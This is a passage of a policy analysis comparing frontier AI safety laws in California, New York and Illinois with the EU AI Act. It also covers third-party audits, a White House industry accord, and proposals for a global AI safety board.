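California, New York and Illinois borrowed from one another's frontier AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a shared regulatory template, with Illinois closely following the other two states' definitions and thresholds. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, she complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Later amendments aligned the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

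There is much less evidence of borrowing from the EU. The Illinois bill's sponsors and the state's governor presented it as a response to inaction in Congress, and WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) traces it to California and New York. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis of SB 53, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, all American, as the groups behind that bill. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the AI Act with the state laws because all of them require developers to assess and disclose risks, but that similarity doesn't show that the states borrowed from the EU.

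American states had no need to take their compute threshold from the EU. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already used 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers had to report to the federal government, almost six weeks before EU negotiators reached their compromise on general-purpose models. Similarly, leading companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and both American and European legislators then turned much the same industry practice into law.

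European influence could still have worked indirectly. Siegmann and Anderljung expected other governments to find an EU rule easier to adopt once companies complied with it, because it would then add little to the companies' burden. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the Code, supported Illinois's bill throughout, according to CBS News' *Pritzker to sign Illinois bill aimed at artificial intelligence accountability*. Their support fits that theory, but it fits equally well with two companies backing a law that mostly required what they had been doing before the Code existed.

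European law plays only a small part in Illinois's rules. A developer can satisfy the state by following a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent, but not by complying with EU law. Developers must, however, describe how they use "international standards" in their frameworks, and a future European standard for frontier models could enter American practice that way.

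### Where the states go further

Illinois is the only one of the four jurisdictions to require an outside audit. From January 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has followed the law and its own framework. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must report on significant departures and on the company's internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

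WTOP News reported that New York requires a single audit, but Latham & Watkins found no equivalent in New York or California. The confusion likely comes from New York's original bill, which included third-party auditors until legislators removed them before it passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois would force private auditors to make highly subjective judgements. The objection has some merit, because phrases such as "adequacy of mitigations" leave a lot to interpretation. But most of the audit concerns simpler matters. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, and whether the executive responsible for safety had any real authority, without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

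Even a good auditor will pass a company that writes a lenient framework and follows it faithfully, so external evaluators are still needed to catch the dangers that the framework ignores. From 2028, a developer that sells in both Europe and Illinois will face both audits and external evaluation, which is better than either alone. The AI Office could also use the published audits to decide which companies to question.

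Illinois also bars either the developer or the auditor from having a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's pay depend on the findings. These rules are firmer than the Code's general test of independence, but they don't settle whether a consultancy has such an interest if it earns money by promoting a developer's products, as Accenture might through its partnership with Anthropic.

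New York and Illinois fund supervision by charging large developers a share of the cost of administering their AI laws, while the AI Office has to compete for its posts in the EU's ordinary budget. New York's regulator can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so the state could adopt parts of the Code later without passing another bill.

Illinois's law could influence companies nationwide. WTOP News cites lawmakers' estimate that the three states have about 20 per cent of the American population but about 40 per cent of the country's AI market. Those states and the EU both give companies a reason to run one safety programme instead of several.

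### Washington and Beijing

The US federal government has taken a different course. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

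The accord's contents overlap with the Code, which also calls for clear board-level responsibility and independent checks. But there is no sign that its drafters took them from the Code, and both documents resemble ordinary corporate risk management. One advantage of the accord over the Code is that Meta signed it. Its disadvantage is that companies face no fine for breaking their promises, and no regulator has a right to see their documents.

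Trump has also opposed binding rules abroad. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). His ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, has offered cooperation but said Washington would not let others regulate American companies so much that they could not outpace China (Calea Europeană, *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*). This opposition puts pressure on both the Commission and foreign legislators. A government considering copying Article 55 has to weigh the safety benefit against a possible trade dispute.

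China's rules don't match the 2022 forecast either, at least for frontier models. Its main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, before the EU agreed on its rules for general-purpose models. They require certain services open to the public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and they control what content the services may generate. They don't single out models by training compute, and they exempt models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. That exemption resembles the AI Act's focus on the market, but the Chinese government arrived at it separately.

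### The push for a global agreement

With the United States unwilling to copy its rules, the EU has tried diplomacy. In her annual speech to the European Parliament on 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluating and verifying models, early warning and AI security. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) adds that she presented the AI Act as giving Europe the standing to lead such efforts.

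Six days later about 20 countries, including Canada, Finland, Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, issued a statement at the UN. They agreed to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. The EU offered its support, and its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said it would keep seeking an agreement despite American opposition, according to the Armenian news site mitk.am.

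The EU renewed its push in November after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, von der Leyen called working with Congress an opportunity to discuss global rules but said it would take time. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN. But a friendlier Congress doesn't change the president's view, and a treaty would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. A domestic law on frontier models might be more realistic, though Trump could veto it.

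Virkkunen had earlier told TVN24 that countries unwilling to regulate AI would soon change their minds, because they would otherwise risk very serious incidents. Events up to November only partly support her prediction. The UN statement and the White House accord both came after the break-ins of summer 2026, but neither agreement created a legal duty. Illinois's legislators had passed their bill in May, before the attack on Hugging Face, so it was not a response to that attack.

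The most concrete proposal for an institution came in September, when Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a "technology stability board". He modelled it on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and recommends rules to governments. In June Carney, a former central bank governor, had compared dependence on a few AI models to the links between banks in 2008. The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports that he made that comparison in response to the American export ban that had taken two Anthropic models offline.

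Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said a proposed global safety board would test AI models before release to see whether they behave as intended. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that he discussed the board with G7 colleagues on 22 September. On 3 December he called the matter urgent but would not confirm that the board would be created, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Canada is an unusual sponsor because Solomon said when he took office that it would not regulate AI alone if the United States and China weren't interested (paNOW).

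The Financial Stability Board is a model for only part of this plan. It recommends rules, which national authorities enforce, but it has no laboratory and doesn't inspect banks. A body that tests unreleased AI models would need computing power, specialists and access to very valuable trade secrets. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, prefers the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, which is closer to what testing would require. But that agency inspects nuclear sites because states have agreed to let it in, and the United States has shown no interest in a similar agreement on AI.

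The AI Act could partly make up for this, because the Commission can legally demand access to a model sold in Europe and a new board could not. The EU could share its test methods and general findings with the board, though its confidentiality rules would limit what it shared about individual companies. In November, the civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders about verification also urged them to back the Canadian proposal.

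After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a line for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. The EU is not a party to these talks between the two countries that build most of the leading models.

### What wider adoption would do for frontier risk

Ten more countries could copy the AI Act without any of them gaining authority over a leading laboratory, though they would still have some influence as customers. If a provider earns 20 per cent of its revenue in the EU, a three-month ban there would cost it 5 per cent of a year's revenue. If countries providing another 15 per cent joined the ban, the loss would rise to almost 9 per cent. Washington would also find it harder to respond with trade measures against a larger group than against a single target.

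The countries that host the laboratories have far more direct power over them. In June the American government took two models offline worldwide, which the Commission had no power to do. California can regulate how a company trains a model and uses it internally, before Europe's rules on market placement matter. A modest improvement in Californian law could therefore reduce frontier risk more than a copy of Article 55 in a country with no large developer.

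Adoption would also spread the rules' flaws. The Code and all three state laws let developers decide which risks are acceptable. If a company's framework overlooks a danger, regulators in the EU, California, New York and Illinois may all be relying on the same mistake. A model like DeepSeek-V3 falls below all their compute thresholds. The Commission can still bring such a model under its rules by designating it, but a state that copied only the threshold would miss it. Differences between regulators, such as Illinois's audits, therefore have some value.

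Common rules would help most where a company that showed restraint alone would fall behind its rivals. Testing and documentation cost the largest developers little, so a single jurisdiction can require them without much effect on competition. A company that stops developing a dangerous model loses far more if a rival continues, and fear of that loss was the argument for dropping Anthropic's pledge to pause. A rule that also bound Anthropic's American and Chinese rivals would remove much of the reason to continue development, but European law can bind those rivals only to the extent that they want to sell in Europe.
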